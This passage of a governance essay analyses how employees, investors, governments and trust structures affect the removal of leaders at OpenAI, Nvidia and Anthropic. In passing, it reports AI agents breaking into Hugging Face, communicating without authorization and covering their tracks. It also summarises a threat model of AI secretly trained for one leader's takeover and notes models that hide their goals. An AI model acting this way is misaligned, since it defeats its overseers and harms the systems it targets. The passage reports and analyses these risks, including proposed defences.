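Staff pressure was probably not the only cause. A person familiar with the decision said Brockman had doubts too. The timing fits. Leading the Future had expected the second payment in the first quarter, but it had not arrived by the end of March, well before the argument on Slack. Brockman also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The employees may have pushed him toward something he was already considering.

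Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, puts more weight on a wider backlash. By September, the super PAC's reputation was so poor that about a hundred Democratic campaign workers wrote a letter urging their party to refuse its money. The letter came three months after Brockman's message, so it cannot have influenced him, but general public hostility to AI may have.

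In July, some employees pooled more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. They evidently didn't think Brockman's retreat was enough. The Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his reversal, though it had an obvious interest in claiming victory. Leading the Future remained well funded, with $50 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Employees changed what Brockman did with $25 million, but his power over OpenAI still increased. By late August he was running its daily operations, and his responsibilities had grown as other executives left, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which draws on reporting by The Verge. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that month that her time at the company was ending after eight months in the job.

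### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

About four months after Brockman gave way, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine what happened, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

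OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had investigated thoroughly (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement to NPR, it said that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

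The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs allowed, and that the company was still making its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. They denied leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor.

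Their individual accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni, who was trying to get companies to agree to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In the letter, the three say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers, and coordinated with directors and top executives.

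OpenAI said it fired Wang for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that its technical staff failed to remove it when she asked. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Wang's case supports OpenAI's statement that the dismissals were not only about METR. It does not show that firing her was proportionate, and the company has published nothing that would let outsiders judge. Korbak's account is consistent with a real violation, since his job of talking to METR did not entitle him to tell it everything. Outsiders can't tell whether he did anything wrong without knowing what information he passed on.

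The three fired researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". Wang warned remaining employees that those who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A research leader told staff in an internal memo that the company did not fire people for raising concerns.

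The evidence of a chilling effect comes mainly from the researchers OpenAI fired, who could no longer observe the company from inside. Still, employees could become more cautious even if most of them believed OpenAI. Suppose an engineer thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the researchers are right. If they are, she expects a frank call with an outside evaluator to carry a 20 percent risk of dismissal, which would cost her $2 million in shares. If they are wrong, the call carries no risk. On average the call costs her $40,000, so she may let somebody else make it. She would worry less if OpenAI set out exactly which conduct was forbidden, as the researchers asked. Whistleblower law probably would not protect her, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

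There is no public evidence that the three were trying to unseat Altman or that he ordered their dismissal, so it would be premature to call the dismissals a purge. Korbak said the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. But a worried board would most want to hear from people who know a great deal about safety problems and have contacts outside the company, so losing them can weaken the board, whatever the reason for their dismissal.

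### Leaving as a protest

Employees who dislike how a leader runs the company can also resign, and several of OpenAI's safety staff did so in 2024. Jan Leike said when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who also left, suggested the company was sowing divisions among its staff.

Outsiders could tell from these resignations that something was wrong, but often couldn't tell what it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, accused OpenAI of racing recklessly. In a newspaper article about the company's critics, his only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the complaints may have lacked detail because employees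 had signed agreements that limited what they could say. OpenAI later loosened those restrictions.

A resignation also removes a critic from the company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about quality leave first, an organization loses those who might have complained most effectively. Suppose 30 people in a department of 100 would openly oppose the leader on safety. If 20 of them resign and only two of their 20 replacements share their views, the number of opponents falls from 30 to 12 without the leader dismissing anybody.

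The loss is worse if the people who leave are those who would speak first. In the earlier example of ten managers, open opposition could spread only because one of them would speak out regardless of what the others did. If that manager has resigned, the other nine stay quiet because nobody speaks first.

When employees resist a leader also matters. Leike resigned six months after he had called for the directors to resign, and by then most of the directors who had dismissed Altman had left the board. His support during the crisis might have helped them more than his resignation could. But he may have changed his mind about the company only after Altman returned.

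A departure can still have a large effect if outsiders are already paying attention. NPR reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in 2026, and lawmakers noticed the researcher's warnings about the direction of the technology. Employees who threaten to leave, unlike those who have left, can withdraw the threat in return for a concession. OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023 without carrying out their threat, though *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that experts still expected some of them to leave.

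### Why staff can change a decision more easily than a leader

Brockman could satisfy most of his critics with one message, and he kept his job, his standing and $25 million. A leader whose staff demand that he resign can satisfy them only by giving up his job, so he has a strong reason to fight.

Suppose a continuing dispute with the staff would do a leader 5 points of harm through lost work and resignations. If the disputed donation is worth 3 points to him, he gives it up. If his job is worth 40, he endures the dispute, and the staff would have to make it more than eight times as harmful before he preferred to leave. The staff can also drop a dispute over a donation once he gives way, but if they try to remove him and fail, they have to go on working for him.

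Employees can also oppose a decision without agreeing on much else. A critic of the super PAC could think Brockman was very good at his job, and a campaign to remove him would have lost that critic's support.

Senior managers can join this kind of dissent, which makes it safer for everyone else. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. The signers included 394 OpenAI employees, among them the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a comment published with the statement, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said it helped to "establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Coup plotters also use broadcasts to create common knowledge, but an OpenAI employee who signed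 this statement was agreeing with her chief scientist and was not challenging any leader's position.

OpenAI's response to the three dismissed researchers shows the same difference between policies and people. The company said it agreed with their recommendations, including continued access for outside evaluators, but defended firing them. Agreeing committed it to little that was new, because Altman had already promised in September to give evaluators more access. Taking the researchers back would have meant admitting a mistake and overruling the managers who had dismissed them.

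Employees can probably influence only a narrow range of decisions. The donation was outside OpenAI's main business, publicly embarrassed the company and, by most accounts, had few defenders among the employees. A leader would be less likely to give in on a decision that brought in most of the revenue, or on one that protected his own position, such as who sits on the board. Employees who own shares would also be less united about such decisions.

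### What happens when AI does the work

Staff can put pressure on a company only because it needs them, and AI companies are trying to automate much of their employees' work. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself. If they succeed, a threat by nearly all the staff to quit may worry a chief executive or a board less than it did in 2023.

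Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) develops this argument for states and for AI companies. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms the best human experts could replace them, and its developers could train it to obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then become much less effective. After a takeover, the new ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who helped. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each needed no more computation than a human brain.

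Forethought also describes how this might begin inside a company. Managers replace senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to also refuse unethical orders, but managers overrule them, arguing that this would hurt productivity. The chief executive can then tell the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and no human employee has to know. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them.

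A leader in that position would no longer have to persuade, pay or frighten most of the people whose support this research treats as essential. He also would not have to worry about a general who stays silent to see which side is winning.

There are reasons to doubt that automation will go this way. Forethought itself stresses that AI systems will not be loyal to leaders by default, and that developers will face pressure to make them follow the law and ordinary ethical norms. Someone would have to train personal loyalty into them, and until AI does that work too, employees could notice and refuse. NPR reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also communicated without authorization and tried to cover their tracks. If a leader cannot trust his systems to stay within their instructions, he cannot count on them to defend him in a crisis, and he needs human staff to watch them.

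Automation may also make the remaining employees more important. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work at a laboratory and nine-tenths of the staff quit. If the AI can carry on without them, the laboratory loses only 18 percent of its output, compared with 90 percent if people had done everything. But if every project also needs a human at some stage, such as checking that a new model is safe to use, and the staff who stay can handle only a tenth of the projects, output still falls by 90 percent. The effect of automation on a threat to quit depends less on AI's share of the work than on whether people still do anything essential.

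Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of these dangers required AI far more capable than the systems of the time. That is less reassuring now that companies think automated research could be close. But running a whole company without human cooperation is still a long step beyond automating research.

Automation could help a board remove a leader. If AI could have kept most of OpenAI's work going in 2023, the directors might have held out against the employees' threat to quit. Friendship with Altman and concern about a share sale would not have been reasons for the models to stop working. A successor could take over a working laboratory on the day of the dismissal if its AI systems take instructions from whoever the company has lawfully appointed. But if the leader personally controls the systems, or has trained them to obey him, the board's vote may have no practical effect.

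Forethought recommends that companies audit their models for hidden loyalties, share access to their most capable systems among several independent parties, and build security that even senior executives cannot bypass. It concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections. Employees have more power to insist on them while the company still needs their work. Staff who expect to lose that bargaining power have a reason to use it early, just as soldiers have a reason to act early if they expect a ruler to cut their pay.

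## How investors and governments affect a removal

Staff can reverse a leader's dismissal only while the company needs their work. Investors have similar power over a company that needs their money, and AI companies need a lot of it. Governments can intervene too. In November 2026 the directors of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, forced out their chief executive, Jensen Huang. They reinstated him eleven days later, after a steep fall in the share price and an appeal from President Trump.

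### How investors put pressure on a board

An investor who objects to a dismissal can threaten to withhold something the company will soon need, such as cash, computing power or a contract. The threat works best when the company is running short, as WeWork was in 2019. But carrying it out reduces the value of the investor's own stake.

An investor spends less by hiring the staff away, at least if the staff are most of what it was paying for. But employees have to agree to move, so only an investor on their side can do this.

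A lawsuit can take months, while a contest over a leader may end within days. Delaware judges also seldom second-guess a board's decision. The prospect of a suit may still worry directors who want to avoid years of depositions.

Shareholders of a listed company can also sell their shares. Unlike a manager who takes sides, they don't have to reveal an opinion, and selling can benefit them even if nobody else sells. Sellers still influence one another, because an investor who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first. A lower share price reduces the value of employees' shares, makes it more expensive for the company to raise money, and gives shareholders a reason to vote the directors out.

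OpenAI was a private company in 2023, so its investors could not sell their stakes on a stock exchange. The table shows what its two most important backers could do and what they did.

| Means of pressure | Microsoft | Thrive Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding money | Had committed about $13 billion; made no public threat to hold any back | Put its purchase of employees' shares on hold |
| Withholding computing power | Supplied OpenAI's cloud computing; made no public threat to cut it off | Had none to withhold |
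| Hiring the staff | Offered jobs to all of them | Made no such offer |
| Suing | Did not sue | Did not sue |
| Selling shares | No public market | No public market |

Microsoft could probably have done the most damage by cutting off OpenAI's computing power, but that would also have hurt Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models. The job offer put pressure on the directors with less harm to Microsoft, and Nadella could make it while saying publicly that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI. The directors may still have worried about losing the computing power.

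Both investors' actions worked through the staff. Microsoft gave employees somewhere to go, and Thrive gave them a financial reason to want Altman back.

### How Nvidia's directors forced Huang out

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had run it ever since. In late October 2026, news reports linked him to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026), she had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US was investigating over the suspected diversion of restricted Nvidia chips to China.

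The CEO's long-time investors, business partners and friends dominated the board, and at first they were reluctant to comment, according to [source]. The CEO had denied an affair since late 2025, when people inside the company first asked him about it. On November 6, [newspaper] cited US officials who said the relationship had been romantic. The company's general counsel then went to the CEO's house, where the CEO confessed. Most directors still did not want to take a public position, but the general counsel told them they had to act.

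The board opened an investigation and said Huang would carry on "without interruption", according to the analyst Nick Patience. On November 11 The New York Times reported that Huang had also been in a relationship with an Nvidia vice-president. The directors met remotely until late that night and, according to Bloomberg, gave him no choice but to resign.

The next morning Nvidia announced his resignation and named its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Harvey Jones became the first chair in the board's history. Patience notes that the chief executive had set the board's agendas until then.

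Jones later called the resignation voluntary. According to Kabas (2026), in *TRANSCRIPT*, Huang told staff he had offered to resign because he had broken the company's code of conduct, which he had helped to write. If Bloomberg's account is right, the directors would have removed him anyway. The board was full of Huang's friends and had been slow to act, but it forced him out within a week of his confession.

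### The campaign for his return

Supporters launched an online petition called Stand with Jensen on the day Huang resigned. Its anonymous organizers asked Nvidia's board to reinstate him during an independent investigation, unless the board could show that his departure was in the company's best interests. They also asked the board to explain its evidence, as OpenAI's employees had asked their board to do in 2023.

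By November 15 the campaign had counted more than 150,000 signatures, according to *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (Evertiq, 2026). More than 7,500 signers said they were current employees, which would be about 18 percent of Nvidia's roughly 42,000 staff, and more than 80,000 said they were shareholders. The campaign did not verify any of these claims. *英伟达没有黄仁勋的第一周* (林, 杨 and 彭, 2026) reports that by November 18 the total was close to 200,000, including more than 10,000 self-described employees. Some current employees told 林, 杨 and 彭 that they and their colleagues had signed.

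Even if all the self-described employees who signed Nvidia's petition were genuine, about three-quarters of the staff had not signed. At OpenAI, more than 95 percent of staff had asked for Altman's return and threatened to leave. Nvidia's petitioners did not threaten to walk out if their demands were refused. There were other signs of support inside the company, such as an internal post urging Huang's return that drew over 1,600 comments, according to *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia engineer who quit over Jensen Huang's departure* reports that one engineer resigned in protest, but admitted after Huang came back that he "may have moved too quickly".

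Technology executives campaigned loudly, and Elon Musk and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, signed the petition. Musk also warned that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and that Nvidia would lose some of them without Huang. If he was right, investors had a practical reason to worry about Huang's departure, whether or not they admired him.

The board initially refused to reinstate Huang. On the morning of November 17, he publicly offered to return. That evening Jones opened a call with analysts by saying that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". None of the eight analysts who asked questions mentioned Huang by name, according to Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. Nvidia also reported record quarterly revenue of about $116 billion, double the figure a year earlier, and its shares rose 5.2 percent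 in after-hours trading. Huang was still in charge during that quarter, so investors could learn little from the results about how the company would do without him.

The next day Kress told staff that they would receive raises and extra shares in December instead of the following year. Employees watching online responded with a stream of thumbs-up symbols. OpenAI's directors had been unable to offer similar reassurance about the share sale.

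### Had Nvidia's board prepared well enough?

Nvidia's directors reversed the removal even though they had taken several steps that critics faulted OpenAI's directors for not taking. They had an interim chief executive who wanted the company to move on, had given staff a reason for the removal, and had found a way to reassure employees about money.

Nvidia had no permanent successor to Huang, which could support the view that boards lose through poor preparation. Scribner (2026), in *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang*, reports that some people doubted Kress could match Huang's technical ability. Kahl (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, argues that the directors seemed unable to offer investors a credible alternative.

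Huang's way of running Nvidia had made a successor hard to find. About 60 executives reported directly to him. One employee told 林 and colleagues that three senior vice-presidents shared a fairly small part of the business, each reporting separately to Huang. He may only have wanted to know what was going on everywhere, but the arrangement also meant that few people below him had experience running several parts of the company together. Similarly, a ruler who keeps his commanders apart leaves none of them ready to replace him.

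The preparation view still holds, but a board has to prepare more than a written explanation and a willing deputy, which were not enough at Nvidia. The directors would have needed to develop a convincing successor years earlier, while Huang was setting their agendas.

### Trump's intervention and the board's reasons

Trump urged Huang to stay before the board accepted his resignation, according to a New York Times report summarized in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang’s Resignation* (2026). On November 16, Trump said he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned. Administration officials spent the following weekend planning his return and offered Nvidia assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*.

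On Sunday, November 22, Trump posted that he hoped the board would reinstate Huang, and the directors voted to do so that night. Semafor reported that Trump had dialed into a board meeting to argue for reinstatement (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Trump would not say whether he had called in, only that he was "represented" there. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Two days after the vote, Huang told staff that he had received no special treatment from the government (Ferreira, 2026, *Jensen Huang denies special government treatment at first Nvidia all-hands since return*).

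Although a president has no vote on Nvidia's board, the federal government decides which chips the company may sell to China, and several federal agencies and congressional committees were looking into Huang or Nvidia. Directors could therefore see the danger of refusing a president even if no one threatened them.

Trump also had money at stake. Nvidia was one of his three largest individual stock holdings at the end of 2025, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, according to *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026). The White House said outside advisers managed his investments without direction from him, and his financial disclosures contain no evidence to the contrary. When asked whether the market's fall had influenced him, Trump said "Probably so" but added that the long term mattered more.

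When Nvidia announced the unanimous vote on November 23, it said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candor and ability to lead after a series of discussions with him. They were also confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk. Jones said his return was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. A committee of independent directors would finish its investigation, and Huang promised to cooperate.

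These reasons explain only part of the reversal. The government's assurance was new and relevant to security, but Jones had told employees that the directors removed Huang over personal conduct and a "lack of candor" (Tian, 2026, *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*). Huang's breach of the code of conduct was just as serious on November 23 as it had been on November 12. The directors also said they were satisfied with his candor before their own investigators had finished.

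Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government "does not possess evidence" of unlawful conduct by Huang, which falls short of clearing him. The Justice Department was still criminally investigating Megaspeed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, was investigating whether Nvidia had misled investors, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

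### How much investors thought Huang was worth

Nvidia's shares had reached a record $239.24 in October. On November 23 they opened at $165.57, 33 percent above the previous Friday's price, which must have been about $124.50. Huang's return therefore recovered only about 36 percent of what each share had lost since October. The investigations and a wider fall in AI shares probably explain much of the remaining loss.

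The jump probably understates how much investors valued Huang, because Friday's price already reflected some chance that he would return. If *p* is that chance, *H* the share price with Huang and *N* the price without him, Friday's price was *pH* + (1 − *p*)*N*, and the jump was (1 − *p*)(*H* − *N*). The full difference, *H* − *N*, is therefore the $41 jump divided by 1 − *p*. If investors gave him a 25 percent chance of returning, the difference was about $55 a share, or a third of the new price. According to Tian's article, prediction-market odds flipped within minutes of the announcement, so most traders had apparently not expected it.

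This reflects more than Huang's ability. Investors may also have expected better treatment from a president who had just fought for him, or been relieved that the contest was over. The effects reached far beyond Nvidia. Nolan reports that the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 5 percent that day. Politicians have a strong reason to take an interest in a chief executive's job when it affects that much of the country's savings.

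### Employees who did not want him back

Hundreds of employees crowded into Nvidia's headquarters to applaud Huang, but one engineer called his return "the worst outcome". Another employee doubted whether they could be comfortable at a company that did not take such affairs extremely seriously. *Nvidia Employees Disgusted* (Landymore, 2026) relays both complaints from other outlets.

Kabas spoke to three current employees for *Affairs shattered Huang’s ‘cult of personality’ within Nvidia, current employees say*. They used pseudonyms because they feared reprisals at work. One had already noticed a cult of personality around Huang but had not expected him to be "this bulletproof".

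A few interviews cannot show how common these views were, but they are direct evidence that some people at Nvidia hid their opinions from the company. There is little such evidence about the employees who signed OpenAI's letter.

### Comparing Nvidia with OpenAI

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who removed the leader | Four of the six directors | The board, which unanimously accepted his resignation |
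| Stated reason | Lack of candor toward the board | Personal conduct and lack of candor |
| Who pressed for his return | Nearly all the staff, Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors | Investors, technology executives, some of the staff and President Trump |
| Time out of office | Four days | Eleven days |
| What the board kept | One of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, an outside review, and a board seat denied to Altman for less than four months | The chair, the investigation, and a new committee on national security and exports |

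Boards can usually make a removal for misconduct last. Tian gives the examples of Mark Hurd, whom HP pushed out in 2010, and Harry Stonecipher, whom Boeing removed in 2005. Neither returned, but neither had founded the company he ran, and no president campaigned for either of them.

Nvidia's directors ended up with more formal control than they had in October. Jones remained chair, and the company began looking for a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee instead of to Huang. But in Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, says Huang has learned that "he can do anything he wants" and get away with it. That goes too far, since the board did make him leave once. Still, Huang has good reason to doubt that a second removal would last if he defied the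 new committee.

By coup researchers' seven-day rule, Huang's removal would count as a success even though he came back.

The Huang case shows that a board can reverse its removal of a leader when investors and a president want the leader back, even if the board has legal authority and serious grounds and the company is still running well. The case provides no direct evidence of how investors would treat a leader who neglected the dangers of AI, because the board did not remove Huang for that reason.

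Safety grounds might be harder to defend, because investors can judge an admitted affair more easily than a disputed risk from a new model. But they might also be easier to defend, because Huang's supporters could dismiss his affairs as a private matter, while few people would say that about endangering the public. National security was an unusual ground because the government could largely refute it by telling the directors that it saw no threat. If officials began certifying AI models as safe, they might be able to help a leader keep the job in the same way when a safety-minded board wanted a removal.

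### When investors or officials want the leader gone

Investors and officials can also push a leader out. Investors led the removals at Uber and WeWork, and US officials helped start Huang's fall by telling the Financial Times about his affair while the board was doing little. On November 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a wholesale cleanup at Nvidia. Trump publicly backed Huang the next day.

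Political pressure continued after Huang returned. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision "reckless", and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted Huang and the directors to testify in public. California's attorney general was also investigating the company. Directors would struggle to predict which side a government will take when its president and treasury secretary disagree so openly.

Musk's lawsuit, which failed in May 2026, also sought to remove Altman. But Musk owned a competitor, so the suit is poor evidence of what ordinary investors want.

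Ordinary investors have limited reason to remove a leader over safety. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion under its current leader and would be worth $450 billion under a successor. The leader's recklessness adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $4 trillion of damage to everyone else. The extra risk costs shareholders an average of $10 billion (2 percent of $500 billion), less than the $50 billion they would lose by replacing the leader, so they want to keep the leader. It costs society as a whole, including shareholders, an average of $90 billion (2 percent of $4.5 trillion), so society would be better off with the successor.

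Making the company pay for the damage would not change the shareholders' minds, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. They would still want the leader removed only if the added risk of disaster were above 10 percentage points. A fund that owns shares in almost every large company would be more cautious, because the disaster would also damage its other investments.

Investors are most useful to a board when the leader is endangering the company's value, as Neumann was at WeWork. If the leader mostly endangers people outside the company, investors will probably oppose the board unless a regulator or a large customer makes the leader's conduct expensive for the company before a disaster occurs.

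### Staff without investors, and investors without staff

OpenAI's staff might have brought Altman back without help from investors. Most of them had publicly sided with him before Microsoft publicly offered them jobs, and losing even half its researchers would have badly damaged the company. But without that offer, each employee would have had to find another job or wait for Altman to raise money and obtain computing power. The directors would have had more time to explain themselves and find a successor whom staff could accept, and employees who hesitated to resign with nowhere to go might have listened.

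Altman's investors would probably have had more trouble reinstating him without the staff's support. They could not vote out the nonprofit's directors, and Microsoft's job offer would have mattered little if nobody had accepted it. Microsoft could still have threatened OpenAI's access to computing power. But if most researchers had agreed to work under Murati, Nadella would have had less reason to risk Microsoft's own products to bring Altman back.

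Nvidia's investors depended less on employees because they could sell their shares without anyone's cooperation and, as stockholders, elect the company's directors. There was no mass walkout, and the company had just reported record revenue, so a staff revolt probably didn't cause the board's reversal. Employees' support probably made it easier for the board to take Huang back, and some employees may have influenced the directors as shareholders.

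The investors' influence is much harder to separate from Trump's. On November 17 the directors refused to reinstate Huang, but they gave way after several days of heavy selling and a weekend of pressure from the White House. Either might have been enough on its own. The best evidence would be minutes of the Sunday meeting or testimony from directors about what they would have done if Trump had not intervened.

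The Nvidia case also does not show what investors can do when staff oppose them. If thousands of engineers had threatened to leave over Huang's return, his return might have lowered the share price, and investors might have preferred Kress.

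## Whether trusts, special shares and staff votes can make a removal hold

Nvidia's stockholders could vote out directors who removed Jensen Huang. People who design unusual company structures think they can prevent this in advance. If trustees with no financial stake choose most of the directors, investors cannot vote those directors out, even when the share price falls.

Nobody could vote out OpenAI's directors in 2023, but they still had to negotiate over their own replacements, and Altman ended up proposing the new board. This seems to be a counterexample to the idea that a removal will hold if nobody can vote the directors out. A defender of trusts can reply that a second body would have prevented this outcome. Exhausted directors could have resigned, and trustees who had taken no part in the dispute would have chosen their successors. Altman's supporters would have had to win over two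 groups instead of one, which might have deterred some of them from trying.

Anthropic has gone furthest in building such a body. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent group of "financially disinterested trustees" who help the company balance profit against its public purpose. Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold a special share with a majority of the ordinary votes, on the argument that they are unusually well placed to look after the company's mission.

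Defenders of founder control can also point to share returns. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies can probably demand special shares more easily, so the shares themselves may have added nothing. Still, investors evidently need little compensation to accept them.

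In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the outside designers of the trust wrote that Anthropic saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company has five classes of stock, and only Class A is for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
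|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Shares 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

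The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders choose them, although they own only about a tenth of Anthropic. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion between them. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund and described this as about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that selling more stock to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote.

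A majority of the seven founders directs that vote, so no single founder controls it, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). If they can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A holders, and public investors in effect decide. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

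The trust has five posts, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees choose one another by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They have no authority over strategy or daily management.

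None of the four made a career in AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Their backgrounds may matter less when a leader is dismissed for dishonesty, which a central banker can judge as well as anyone, than when the dismissal is over the dangers of a model.

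The trustees' independence also depends on how they are chosen and what jobs they take afterwards. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders had helped select the first trustees, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which created the vacancy, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive, although nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. Banning such moves for a few years would remove doubts about trustees' motives.

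For one of the trust's four board seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice of director, or refuse to let the trust remove that director without cause, and the staff then vote on the question. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee and chairs the board. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. The exemption allows an executive to help decide whether to oppose the trust.

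### Counting the votes to dismiss Dario Amodei

If Anthropic follows the usual Delaware pattern, a board meeting needs at least four directors, even if some of the seven seats are empty, and a decision needs a majority of the directors present.

When every seat is filled, the trust's four directors can dismiss Amodei if they all agree, outvoting the two Amodeis and the seventh director 4 to 3. If those three stay away to block the meeting, dismissal becomes easier, because four directors make a quorum and only three of them then need to vote for it.

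If one of the four refuses, the motion fails by 3 to 4. The trust can then replace the reluctant director, and the board can vote again. With four trustees in post, at least three would have to agree to the replacement. But if the reluctant director holds the seat with the condition, the nominating committee can object, and the dismissal may depend on the staff.

A vacancy changes the count a good deal. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors at Anthropic, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The table assumes that the three remaining trust directors all want to dismiss Amodei and the other three directors don't.

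| What the other three directors do | Present | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attend and vote against | 6 | 4 | Fails, 3 to 3 |
| Amodei attends but abstains; two vote against | 6 | 4 | Fails, 3 to 2 |
| Amodei stays out of the meeting; two vote against | 5 | 3 | Passes, 3 to 2 |
| All stay away | 3 | – | No valid meeting |

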